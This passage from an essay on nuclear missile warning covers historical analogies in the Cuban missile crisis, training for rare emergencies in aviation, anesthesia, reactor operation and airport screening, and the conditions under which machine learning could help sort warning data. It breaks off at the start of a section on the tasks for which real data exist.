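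## Historical analogies as borrowed experience

A president who has never practiced for a nuclear alarm still knows some history. American leaders of the early Cold War remembered Pearl Harbor, and most had opinions about the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war. If a leader could recognize a first nuclear crisis by its likeness to such events, other people's experience might make up for some of what he lacks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good test of this idea because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings.

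### What leaders use analogies for

Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist who studied the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam, defined a historical analogy as an inference that if two events are alike in one respect, they may also be alike in another. According to Tierney's summary in *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (2007), Khong thought leaders use analogies to define a problem, judge what is at stake and think of possible responses. They also use them to judge how likely each response is to succeed, whether it is right and what dangers it carries.

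A leader who sees a crisis as another Munich can decide at once what the problem is, what is at stake and how to respond. He concludes that an aggressor is testing him and that the stakes are much larger than the territory in dispute, because the aggressor will soon want more. He believes that he must stand firm and that any concession would be shameful and dangerous.

Reasoning from a historical analogy in a crisis looks much like a fire commander's recognition-primed decision. But a commander has met many fires and has usually found out whether he read each one correctly, while a leader has a handful of analogies, each based on a single event. The leader knows how each event ended, but not how it would have ended if people had acted differently, for example if Britain had been firmer in 1938.

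Leaders also tend to pick the cases they remember best, which may not be the ones that fit. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, thought that events people witness early in adult life strongly influence how they see later ones. Specialists do something similar. In 2017, a writer in the national security publication War on the Rocks compared North Korea's control of its nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's, while two other analysts had compared it to Pakistan's. The writer admitted that the Soviet Union was "the case I know best outside the United States."

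The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that making policy by analogy is inherently flawed, but also that in a crisis "history is all that's left to inform our actions." The second claim is too strong for 1962, when Kennedy's advisers also had photographs and military estimates. But the advisers could not tell from either how the Soviet Union would react to an attack on its missiles.

### Pearl Harbor as an argument against a surprise attack

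On October 16, 1962, CIA officials showed Kennedy and his advisers photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Most of the advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready to fire. A warning might give the Soviets time to hide the missiles or prepare them for launch, and hardly anyone discussed whether a surprise attack would be wrong. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Kennedy said that the United States would "certainly" take out the missiles, and the meeting ended with the Pentagon studying a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion.

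Pearl Harbor came up that evening, after the president had left the room. General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, said a surprise attack of that kind frightened him because it would be only the beginning. In Khong's terms, he was using the analogy to judge danger, since the Japanese raid had started almost four years of war. The next day his boss, John McCone, used it to judge right and wrong, warning in a memo that the United States might have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment." On October 18 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told the president that striking without warning "is like Pearl Harbor" and that people might expect such conduct from the Soviet Union, but not from the United States.

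Tierney, who listened to the recordings, considers Ball's remark a turning point. Kennedy had been objecting to a warning, but after it he sketched a plan to announce the discovery on Friday and bomb on Saturday, so that "it isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense." When a general proposed attacking on Sunday, Kennedy replied that "Sunday has historic disadvantages." By October 22 he had given up on any immediate strike and announced a naval blockade.

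Tierney concludes that the analogy alone would have been enough to rule out a surprise attack. This is hard to establish from a single case in which Kennedy had several other reasons against it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had just told him that the United States could probably keep track of the missiles after a warning, which weakened one of his objections to giving one. Kennedy also doubted that the bombers would destroy every missile. He combined this doubt with the analogy when he told congressional leaders, "you would do the Pearl Harbor attack and you'd only get half." The recordings better support the more modest conclusion that the analogy made a strike without warning seem much worse than a strike with one.

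Nobody in the recorded meetings questioned the comparison, although Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, later recalled telling Kennedy in private that it was "silly." The administration had shown few such scruples when it backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961 and plotted to assassinate Fidel Castro. Tierney's explanation is that, unlike those operations, bombers coming in from the sea looked like Pearl Harbor.

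### What people said in 1962 and what they remembered later

The most famous use of the analogy was reportedly in a note that nobody has found, and it may never have happened. In his posthumous memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, says that on the first day he passed the president a note: "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." (Hideki Tojo was Japan's prime minister in 1941.) Theodore Sorensen, a White House adviser who helped with the memoir, had already published a different version, in which Robert Kennedy handed the note to Sorensen a day later.

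On the recordings from October 16, Robert Kennedy favored an invasion and wondered aloud about a pretext, perhaps to "sink the Maine again or something." (The explosion of the battleship *Maine* in 1898 helped start a war with Spain.) The historian Sheldon Stern wrote three books about the recordings. He argues in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* that nobody should still treat *Thirteen Days* as a reliable account of the meetings.

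But Robert Kennedy did make the argument later that week. According to the minutes in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he said on October 19 that an air strike would be very difficult for the president "with all the memory of Pearl Harbor." He added that a sneak attack was not in American traditions, and that the Soviets needed some room to pull back. The memoir is roughly right about his argument but wrong about when he adopted it. He changed his mind after two days of listening to other people, while the memoir makes him seem to have recognized the right analogy at once, as an expert would.

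The best-known use of Munich is recorded in the transcript by Naftali, Zelikow and May (2001), *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On October 19 General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told the president that a blockade would lead straight to war and said, "This is almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich." The remark was personal, because Kennedy's father had supported appeasement as ambassador to Britain in 1938. Kennedy still chose the blockade. American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* holds that officials used the comparison extensively during the crisis. Tierney thinks that many had absorbed its lesson and did not need to mention it, which may be true but is difficult to check.

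The evidence for the 1914 analogy is weaker. Robert Kennedy remembered a conversation in the president's office on October 23 about *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's new history of how the First World War began. The president said that the governments of Europe had seemed to "tumble into war" through stupidity and misunderstanding. No recording confirms this, and Tierney relies on a biography for a similar conversation between the brothers.

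Documents from the time do confirm the worry. According to the minutes of October 19, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a pause after any action, so that the two powers would not slide from one step to the next into nuclear war. On October 23, Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asking that both of them "do nothing to allow events to make the situation more difficult to control." Neither passage mentions 1914. Kennedy may have got the idea from Tuchman, or he may have already had it and found that her book illustrated it well.

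After October 22, most analogies disappeared from the recorded meetings. The advisers had come to think their situation was largely unique, and they made some of the most dangerous decisions of the crisis with little reference to earlier cases.

### Resemblances that should not matter

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether superficial similarities to past events can change people's advice. In *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981), he asked political science students what the United States should do in an imaginary crisis where an aggressive neighbor threatened a small democracy. The crisis was essentially the same for everyone, but some students read a version whose details recalled the Second World War, and others read one that recalled Vietnam. Refugees fled in railway boxcars in the first version and in small boats in the second, and officials held their briefing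 in Winston Churchill Hall or Dean Rusk Hall, respectively.

Students who read the Second World War details recommended stronger intervention, although details such as the name of a building have no bearing on whether intervention would work. Gilovich found a similar effect when people judged the prospects of college football players with an irrelevant connection to a famous professional.

The students had no advisers to correct them and nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a president. But if Tierney is right about the bombers coming in from the sea, a superficial resemblance influenced some of the most experienced officials in Washington, even though they had days to think about it.

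An analogy could matter more during a missile warning because officials would have no time to consider a second one. An official who thought of the Opana radar contact, which an officer explained away before the attack on Pearl Harbor, would be inclined to believe the warning. One who thought of November 1979 would be inclined to suspect a computer error. Thinking of Munich would favor a firm response, and thinking of 1914 would favor delay. How easily one of these real events comes to mind is no evidence that it fits the current warning.

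### Samples of one or fewer

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by the organizational scholars James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, examines how an organization can learn about events it has experienced once or never. One approach is to study the single case in more detail, since it contains many smaller decisions whose results people can observe. Another is to also study events that nearly happened and events that people can only imagine.

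On October 23, 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, bombers would destroy an antiaircraft missile site once the president approved. On October 27, a missile shot down a plane and killed the pilot. By Robert Kennedy's account, almost all the advisers wanted to attack the next morning. The president held back and asked for proof that the plane had not simply crashed. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

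People can learn opposite lessons from a near miss like this one. March and his colleagues pointed out that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both of danger and of pilots' ability to avoid it. Readers may see in October 27 a president firmly in control, or a plan, made in advance, that came close to starting a war. Brown and Odom likewise drew opposite lessons from the false alarms of 1979.

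Organizations that run dangerous equipment value near misses highly. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes them as early warnings that do little harm themselves but reveal weaknesses that could later cause an accident. But *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a study of one hospital in China, found that learning from them was much harder than expected. Hospitals can at least compare their near misses with mistakes that harmed patients, but no such comparison is possible for nuclear near misses because no crisis has ended in nuclear war.

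Imagined histories can be partly sound. Robert Kennedy believed that the advisers would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. The recordings support him, because most of the group favored a surprise attack on the first day. But the outcome would also have depended on the Soviet response, which we can only guess. In Robert Kennedy's memoir, LeMay assures the president that the Soviets would not react at all, and the president does not believe him.

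### Every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear war

People who study nuclear crises also face a *selection problem*. None of their cases ended in nuclear war, so they cannot compare decisions that led to one with decisions that avoided it. Anything leaders did in every crisis, whether wise or foolish, seems to have worked every time. If one of these crises had led to a large nuclear war, many of the people who could have recorded and studied the mistakes would have died.

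Suppose that a certain way of handling a crisis carries a one in five chance of nuclear war. The chance that it works three times in a row is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

A leader who relied on this method in three crises would be slightly more likely than not to avoid nuclear war in all of them, and historians might well praise his judgment. His successors would then have good reason, as far as they could tell, to copy an extremely dangerous method.

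Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know how an event ended tend to think that ending was likely, and they seldom notice that knowing it has changed their opinion. Historians have been correcting for this in their accounts of the Cuban crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis After Sixty Years* (2022) argues that nuclear war was even closer than people realized at the time. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes a trend toward seeing the crisis as "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe" instead of an American victory. If luck played a large part, a future president who copied Kennedy's decisions would be taking more of a risk than the peaceful ending suggests, though good decisions can also need luck.

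The selection problem is the best reason to look at older wars. The crises of 1914 and 1938 were soon followed by war, so they offer examples of failure that nuclear history lacks. But they are limited as analogies because no leader in either year had to decide within minutes whether to fire weapons he might otherwise lose.

### Listing likenesses and differences against the clock

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials how to check analogies before acting on them. They had seen leaders under pressure accept key assumptions without examining them and rely on simple comparisons from their own past. Their "mini-methods" were meant to slow the "plunge toward action," according to War on the Rocks. Officials first write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. Then, for each analogy in use, they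 list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs.

Here is how such a list might have looked in October 1962. The differences from Pearl Harbor come mostly from Acheson and Tierney.

| Comparison | Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor and a surprise strike on Cuba | Aircraft would attack without warning during peacetime. | Japan wanted an empire in Asia, while the United States wanted to remove missiles that the Soviets had secretly placed 90 miles from its coast. Castro and Khrushchev already thought an American attack quite likely. |
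| Munich and the blockade | A government responds to a threatening move without fighting. | Britain and France gave Hitler territory. The blockade gave the Soviets nothing, and the United States could still attack later. |
| 1914 and the missile crisis | Each side's precautions could provoke the other. | In 1962 both leaders knew that a war could destroy their countries within hours. |

Neustadt and May counted the missile crisis as a good use of history. Tierney disagrees because he thinks Kennedy's wise choice rested partly on a poor comparison. The list supports Tierney on the moral question, where the differences are large. Carter's analogy holds up better, because he used Pearl Harbor only to warn that a surprise attack might be the start of a war. Which side had the better cause matters little to that warning, since the Soviets might have retaliated either way. An analogy can therefore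 be useful for one of Khong's tasks and misleading for another, so officials need to write down which question they are asking before they compare the cases.

The method also requires someone who knows the other side well enough to spot the differences. Robert Kennedy recalled that Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, predicted Soviet behavior with uncanny accuracy. Nobody seems to have kept count of Thompson's predictions, but he had at least dealt with Soviet leaders himself and did not have to infer their behavior from Japan's.

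Kennedy's advisers had almost a week before they had to act. On October 19 they split into two groups, wrote out plans for a blockade and an air strike, and criticized each other's work. They spent about two hours on the blockade plan alone, four times as long as a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. The first day of deliberations is a better guide to what they might have done under a missile warning. The president heard no objection based on Pearl Harbor that day, and the analogy took two more days to change his mind.

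Before any alarm sounds in a crisis that lasts for days, officials could examine the analogies that people around the president are using. This would help him judge how likely an attack was to begin with, which strongly affects how much he should believe a warning. Staff could also prepare a short list of the false alarms on record, with what the sensors showed and what caused each one. A duty officer could check a new warning against the list in a minute or two. If the warning matched an old fault, he would have a good reason to doubt it. If it matched none of them, it could come from a real attack or from a fault that nobody had seen before, and he could not use the list to tell which.

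## How pilots, anesthetists and reactor operators prepare for rare emergencies

Missile warning officers can learn from other people's experience by reading about past alarms, and exercises should give them some experience of their own. Airline pilots, anesthetists and nuclear reactor operators also practice for emergencies that most of them will never face, and researchers have tested how well some of this practice works. Airport security screeners practice on fake weapons during their normal work. All four jobs offer evidence on how rehearsal might affect a missile warning crew, although in each of them someone has faced a real emergency or weapon.

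### Pilots who know what is coming

A large modern jet engine fails about once in 100,000 flying hours, so a pilot can fly for a whole career without an engine failure. Airlines therefore retrain their pilots at regular intervals in simulators that copy the cockpit and calculate how the aircraft would respond to the controls. An instructor can stop an engine during takeoff, watch what the pilot does and repeat the failure a few minutes later. The list of drills has traditionally been short. AOPA, an American pilots' association, mentions engine failures when the plane is going too fast to stop on the runway, approaches on one engine, and escapes from wind shear, a sudden change in the wind.

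*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, and attributes much of the decline to training. But aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so these figures cannot show how much training contributed.

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested the training more directly. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary of their 2013 study, they put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it does in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in ways they had not practiced.

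These pilots knew how to respond, because they had done so correctly in the familiar version. They had too little practice at recognizing the emergency, which Geven said people need to learn. A drill that the instructor announces in advance gives no practice at recognition, the skill that Klein's fire commanders relied on most. Surprise can also disrupt the response itself. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, warns that a startled pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure for "the first thing that comes to mind."

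Less predictable training can help. Researchers in Delft gave 20 airline pilots half an hour of simulator practice with engine and rudder failures in a light aircraft. Ten of them knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing and wind, and heard what had gone wrong only after their first attempt at each. Later, all 20 flew a circuit in which one engine slowly lost power and the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the other ten did, and four of that group lost control in the air.

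In a separate test, the airspeed indicator gradually went wrong, a fault neither group had practiced, and the pilots with varied practice did about as well as the others. But they had learned how uneven engine power affects an aircraft, and this helped when a new emergency followed the same principles. With only ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a small general improvement in handling surprises. It also did not test how long the skill lasted.

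A simulator can mislead pilots if engineers have too little data on the real event. When a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls and loses lift. A large airliner needs several thousand feet to recover, so data from real stalls are scarce. Flight Safety Australia's *Legends of the stall* (2021) explains that until recently most simulators for large aircraft did not reproduce stalls accurately, and that training focused mainly on avoiding them. In 2009 the crew of a Colgan Air flight in New York State pulled back on the controls during a stall, overriding the plane's automatic protection, and the plane crashed. American rules now require airline pilots to practice full stalls in an advanced simulator every two years, according to training slides from the Federal Aviation Administration.

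Pilots encounter some problems more often in the air than in the simulator. For *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, researchers asked 13 pilots about losing their sense of the aircraft's position or motion. Eleven said training helped them recognize it when it happened. The pilots had formal training only every few years but typically experienced real disorientation every few days to months, so they had many chances to check what they had learned.

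### A crisis many anesthetists never see

In people with an inherited muscle disorder, certain anesthetic gases and the muscle relaxant succinylcholine can trigger malignant hyperthermia, a reaction in which metabolism runs out of control and the body can overheat dangerously. The *JSA guideline for management of malignant hyperthermia in 2025*, from Japan's society of anesthesiologists, puts the incidence at 0.18 to 3.9 cases per 100,000 general anesthetics.

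Suppose that an anesthetist gives 500 general anesthetics a year for 30 years, or 15,000 in all. At the highest of those rates, the expected number of cases in a career is

15,000 × 3.9 / 100,000 ≈ 0.6

This gives the anesthetist about a 44 percent chance of ever meeting a case, or under 3 percent at the lowest rate. Even a large hospital system has few cases. Cho, Weingarten and colleagues (2025), in *Dantrolene use across surgical and medical care at Mayo Clinic*, searched almost 1.2 million hospital records from 2010 to 2024 for dantrolene, the drug that treats the reaction. They found 118 patients who had received it, but 87 of them had taken it by mouth, which is not how doctors treat the emergency. The remaining 31 patients amount to at most about two emergency uses a year.

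The Japanese guideline on malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anesthetic drugs, advises doctors to give dantrolene without waiting for a definite diagnosis, because the reaction gets worse so quickly. Between 70 and 80 percent of patients died in the 1960s, compared with at most 18 percent by 2010. Among patients who received dantrolene, 10 percent or less died. Doctors may also have become better at spotting mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. An anesthetist who has never seen the reaction can still draw on more than 600 reported cases in Japan alone.

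An anesthetist also has to remember, under pressure, what to do. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues, 2013) tested whether written checklists help. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals handled 106 simulated crises, such as a severe allergic reaction or an air bubble in the bloodstream. The researchers randomly assigned each team to use checklists in half of its crises and to work from memory in the rest. Some of the required steps were as simple as calling for help within a minute.

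Arriaga and colleagues reported that surgical teams in a simulator missed 6 percent of lifesaving steps with checklists and 23 percent from memory. Every team did better with checklists. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who was the trial's senior author, told AHRQ (2013), the government agency that funded it, that surgeons had long thought such crises "too complex for simple checklists to be helpful." The result is strong evidence against that belief, at least in a simulator. The trial measured whether teams took the right steps, not whether patients lived, so it relied on earlier evidence that those steps save lives.

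Checklists may help less in ordinary workplaces. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites another simulation trial, in which a written aid cut the share of missed steps from 33 to 10 percent, but notes that nearly all such evidence comes from simulation because real emergencies are unpredictable. In a trial described in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, checklists made no significant difference when primary care staff faced simulated emergencies at their own clinics. One reason may be that staff needed practice with the equipment as well as reminders to use it, since they misused an adrenaline injector 76 percent of the time.

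### What Three Mile Island changed

The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators could not directly measure the water level around the reactor's core, so they relied on the level in the *pressurizer*, a tank that controls the pressure. That level was high, so they assumed the core was covered. To keep the tank from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives this account.

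The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that candidates from the plant scored above the national average on the NRC's tests and that their training met the NRC's standard. But the operators had practiced on a simulator that could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, which is what they saw on the morning of the accident. They also had no practice with several failures at once. A former reactor operator argues in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that cutting back the water followed from their training. The commission's findings make this plausible, and if it is true, operators who had learned their training better might have made the same mistake sooner.

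The NRC's consultants then found that existing simulators were acceptable only in nearly normal conditions. Under a later rule, operators take their tests in a simulator modeled on a particular plant or in another facility the NRC has approved. According to the NRC's *Task I.A.4*, analysts assumed that the industry would need 62 new simulators at about $7 million each and that these would reduce operator errors by 30 percent. They based the 30 percent mostly on engineering judgment because they had no studies connecting a simulator's realism to error rates.

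After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry also rewrote its emergency procedures. Until then, operators had to work out what had gone wrong before they could choose a procedure (Lochbaum, 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). If they got the cause wrong, they would follow the wrong instructions. NRC's *Task HF4* set the goal of letting them control a problem "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event." Under the new *symptom-based procedures*, operators watch a few conditions that matter in any accident, such as whether the core has enough cooling, and correct any that go wrong. These procedures would have directed the Three Mile Island crew's attention to the loss of cooling, even if nobody had found the stuck valve.

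Writing such procedures requires a good understanding of how reactors behave. NRC's *Task I.C* records that the four American reactor suppliers based their new guidelines on fresh analyses of accidents and other disturbances. The instructions for the worst accidents, in which the core is already damaged, have received much less attention. Lochbaum, who taught reactor technology at the NRC, cites a survey of American plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Every plant had these instructions, but only 60 percent had held an exercise that used them, and 47 percent had formal controls to keep them up to date. At one plant in Tennessee, the instructions relied on equipment that the owner had stopped maintaining and planned to remove.

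### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many countries therefore require airports to use *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the image of a traveler's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues note that screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that the method supplies the targets the job lacks, along with feedback on them.

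The fake images make screeners better at spotting targets, and may also make them less reluctant to report one when targets are rare. At an airport, the downside is usually a few more bag searches.

There may also be simpler ways to catch rare targets, such as having two people check each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what the second reader achieved. In missile warning, officers at different command posts can act as second readers if they have their own sensor data.

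### Rare for one person, or new to everyone

A young anesthetist and a warning officer may both have seen no real cases, but other anesthetists have seen hundreds. Doctors know which early signs matter and which treatment works because some patients recovered and others died. An anesthetist's training can therefore include examples from what Hogarth calls the target setting, while a nuclear exercise cannot.

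The simulators for airliners and reactors were wrong in important ways until people compared them with real events. Accidents exposed some of the errors. Nuclear alert exercises may have similar errors, and waiting for an attack to expose them would be disastrous. Engineers can find some of them by calculation. Before 1979, they could have calculated that a reactor's pressure might fall while its pressurizer level rose. They can also work out what a display would show after the loss of a radar, though not what an enemy would choose to do.

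Pilots, anesthetists and reactor operators also learn from open investigations. The findings on Three Mile Island reached every American plant, and reactor operators set up programs to share news of smaller problems before these led to accidents. There are some good public reports on nuclear warning, including Hart and Goldwater's, but missing records and long secrecy have limited what people could learn from past alarms. There are reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could use a detailed list of weaknesses. But crews with security clearance could still study all the recorded alarms, and governments could exchange the less sensitive cases.

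Doctors can act before they are sure because their first step does relatively little harm if they are wrong. A patient who gets dantrolene for suspected malignant hyperthermia but doesn't need it is usually much better off than one who needs it and has to wait. The Strategic Air Command's rule for starting bomber engines rested on similar reasoning. But a president who retaliated before being sure an attack was real could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm from a faulty chip.

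Airport screening is the closest of the four jobs to missile warning in one respect, because smugglers, like enemy commanders, can adapt to training, whereas engines and muscle disorders cannot. But screeners work with copies of real weapons, and some old lessons still apply when smugglers find a new hiding place. The officers who track Iranian missiles also learn from an enemy who changes tactics. For a nuclear attack, however, exercise writers have to guess both the enemy's first plan and how he would change it after studying the warning system.

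### What a warning crew could borrow

The pilot studies are a good reason to give officers exercises they cannot predict. A crew that knows it is about to rehearse an attack gets practice at reporting attacks, but little at telling one from a fault. It would learn more from a mixture of sensor faults, harmless launches and simulated attacks in no fixed order, some with a radar missing or a crisis in the news. In the Delft experiment, varied practice helped with new problems that shared a principle with the old ones. Warning officers can apply such a principle to new alerts by asking which sensors detected the missiles, but they have no comparable principle for judging what an enemy intends.

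It also matters who writes the exercises. At the company that trained the Three Mile Island operators, the instructors had little contact with the engineers who designed the reactors. The people who build the sensors should help write warning exercises, and so should specialists on the other country who disagree with one another. Their disagreements would at least stop officers from learning one theory of the enemy as fact. High scores in such exercises would still be weak evidence that officers were ready for an attack, just as the operators' good test results were weak evidence that they were ready for the accident.

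Checklists should work for steps whose value people can establish in advance. An officer under stress may forget to ask whether two reports share a source, or to tell another command post that its display is false. A written reminder would take a few seconds. No equivalent evidence supports a checklist that recommends how to retaliate. The clinic trial is also a reason to test a checklist in the real command post with the regular crew, not only with volunteers in a laboratory.

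Symptom-based procedures may be the most useful idea to borrow. Whatever has caused an alarm, officials need working sensors, leaders who can communicate, and enough surviving weapons to retaliate later. Officers can protect these without first deciding whether an attack is real. The 1980 conferences did some of this by preparing airborne command posts. A crew that spent less time looking for the cause of a false alarm would also have more attention left for a real attack that followed, which was one of Hart and Goldwater's worries.

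The comparison with reactors fails if the protective steps frighten the other side. Operators can pump more water into a reactor without provoking anyone, but moving nuclear forces during a crisis could look like preparation for a first strike. Officials would have to choose precautions that an enemy could not easily mistake for an attack. A launch order would also still depend on a diagnosis that no list of symptoms can replace, because a president has to know before firing that the attack is real and who is responsible.

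Inserted threats are poorly suited to live warning systems. A fake gun in a suitcase concerns one screener for a few seconds, while a fake missile on a live display could set off conferences and aircraft movements before anyone explained it. Exercise data accidentally reached live displays in November 1979 and had roughly this effect. If officers knew that some attacks on their screens were tests, they would also have a new reason to doubt a real one. Fake attacks might make them more willing to report attacks in general, and a false alarm here does far more harm than an unnecessary bag search. The same images are much safer on a separate training system, but officers would then know they were training, which removes part of the benefit.

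Presidents could use the quickest of these methods. The Delft pilots improved after half an hour of practice, and a president could spend the same time working through several alarms without knowing which were false, asking each time what the sensors had detected and what he would lose by waiting. He would need to repeat the exercise because crisis skills fade, as *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* notes of operating-room teams. This practice would help him question a warning, but not choose how to respond to a real attack.

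## What can be tested in a machine that has never seen a real attack

A computer can train on more missile launches in an afternoon than an officer will see in a career, and its performance doesn't decline from boredom. Both are advantages in a job where nearly every signal is harmless. But the computer learns from the same record of launches as officers do, and that record contains no nuclear attack. It can therefore do some parts of the job better than people while having no more evidence about nuclear attacks than they do.

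### What machines do in missile warning in 2026

Computers have sorted warning data for decades. The newer method is *machine learning*, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

The best-documented project deals with *false tracks*, which are detections that resemble a missile in flight but come from something else. Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. That is only five or six real events a month, but one squadron saw about 1,000 missiles in 2020, so a single event probably often includes many missiles. A Space Force team proposed software that would use dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to separate real tracks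 from false ones. A trial on more than 100,000 tracks showed that it could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event.

Northrop Grumman was developing the software and aimed to deliver it in early 2025. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET that the software would still show doubtful tracks to an operator. The Space Force does not seem to have announced whether crews now use it.

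A larger program, FORGE, is replacing the ground system that processes the satellites' data. In September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new FORGE software for use. Space Operations Command, the squadron's headquarters, described the software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention AI. The developer, SciTec (2025), wrote that it had put "AI/ML throughout the stack," meaning at every stage of the processing. SciTec has a motive to advertise AI, but it also knows what it built, so some missile warning probably already uses machine learning. This first version supports work on regional conflicts. FORGE should begin supporting the round-the-clock national warning mission by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*.

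Other uses are still proposals. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) with a deadline of September 24, 2026, asks companies for software that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. The software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts or automated systems and display results within five seconds of receiving the data. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes several partnerships between weapons makers and AI companies. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers want AI to help control Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The partnerships and the shield are for missile defense, where a mistake may waste an expensive interceptor, not for deciding whether to retaliate.

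Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. None of these announcements describes a system in service that uses machine learning to judge whether a launch is a nuclear attack.

### Five conditions for using an algorithm

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with those of algorithms. The algorithms did better in 63 studies and worse in only eight, and the rest showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms have a clear advantage when cues are either weak or very strong. Software can find weak cues and use them consistently. When cues are very strong, people make mistakes mainly because their attention lapses, which is why many airports have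 driverless trains.

In missile warning, a rocket motor gives off strong cues, while signs of an enemy's intentions are weak. Software can find a weak cue only by comparing many cases that turned out differently, so an algorithm for judging intentions would need such cases. Kahneman and Klein list this requirement among five conditions for building a useful algorithm.

Engineers must first be confident that they have listed the right variables. Physics supplies most of the variables for recognizing a missile, but recognizing a nuclear attack also requires political ones. NORAD could not have learned from satellite data in 1960, for example, that Khrushchev was in New York. Agahi warns that AI may lack this kind of context. The Pentagon's proposed software would take in intelligence reports, which might supply some of it, but adding information does not show which parts of it predict an attack.

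Engineers must also be able to measure the outcome reliably. Missile warning meets this requirement well, because within about half an hour everyone knows whether a suspected missile has landed, and nobody would dispute a nuclear explosion.

Nuclear warning does not meet the requirement for a body of similar cases, because there has never been a nuclear attack on a country with a warning system. Rarity alone would not rule out an algorithm. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms for approving personal loans even though few borrowers default, and a lender with a million customers still has thousands of defaults to learn from.

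An algorithm must also be worth its cost. The false-track project had a budget of $5.4 million, which seems modest if the algorithm really removes four-fifths of the false tracks. Nobody can make the same comparison for a machine that identifies nuclear attacks, because nobody can estimate how many mistakes it would prevent or cause.

Finally, changing conditions must be unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete. Even the easier tasks meet this condition only in part. Stengel said that engineers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data, and that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has just retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which began in 1970. Many of their successors will fly in much lower orbits. Engineers can adapt the software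 to these changes by retraining it on new launches, but they cannot retrain it on new nuclear attacks, and an enemy planning one would have strong reason to make it look unfamiliar.

### The parts of the job with real data

The conditions give different answers for different tasks, so it makes little sense to approve or reject AI for missile warning as a whole.

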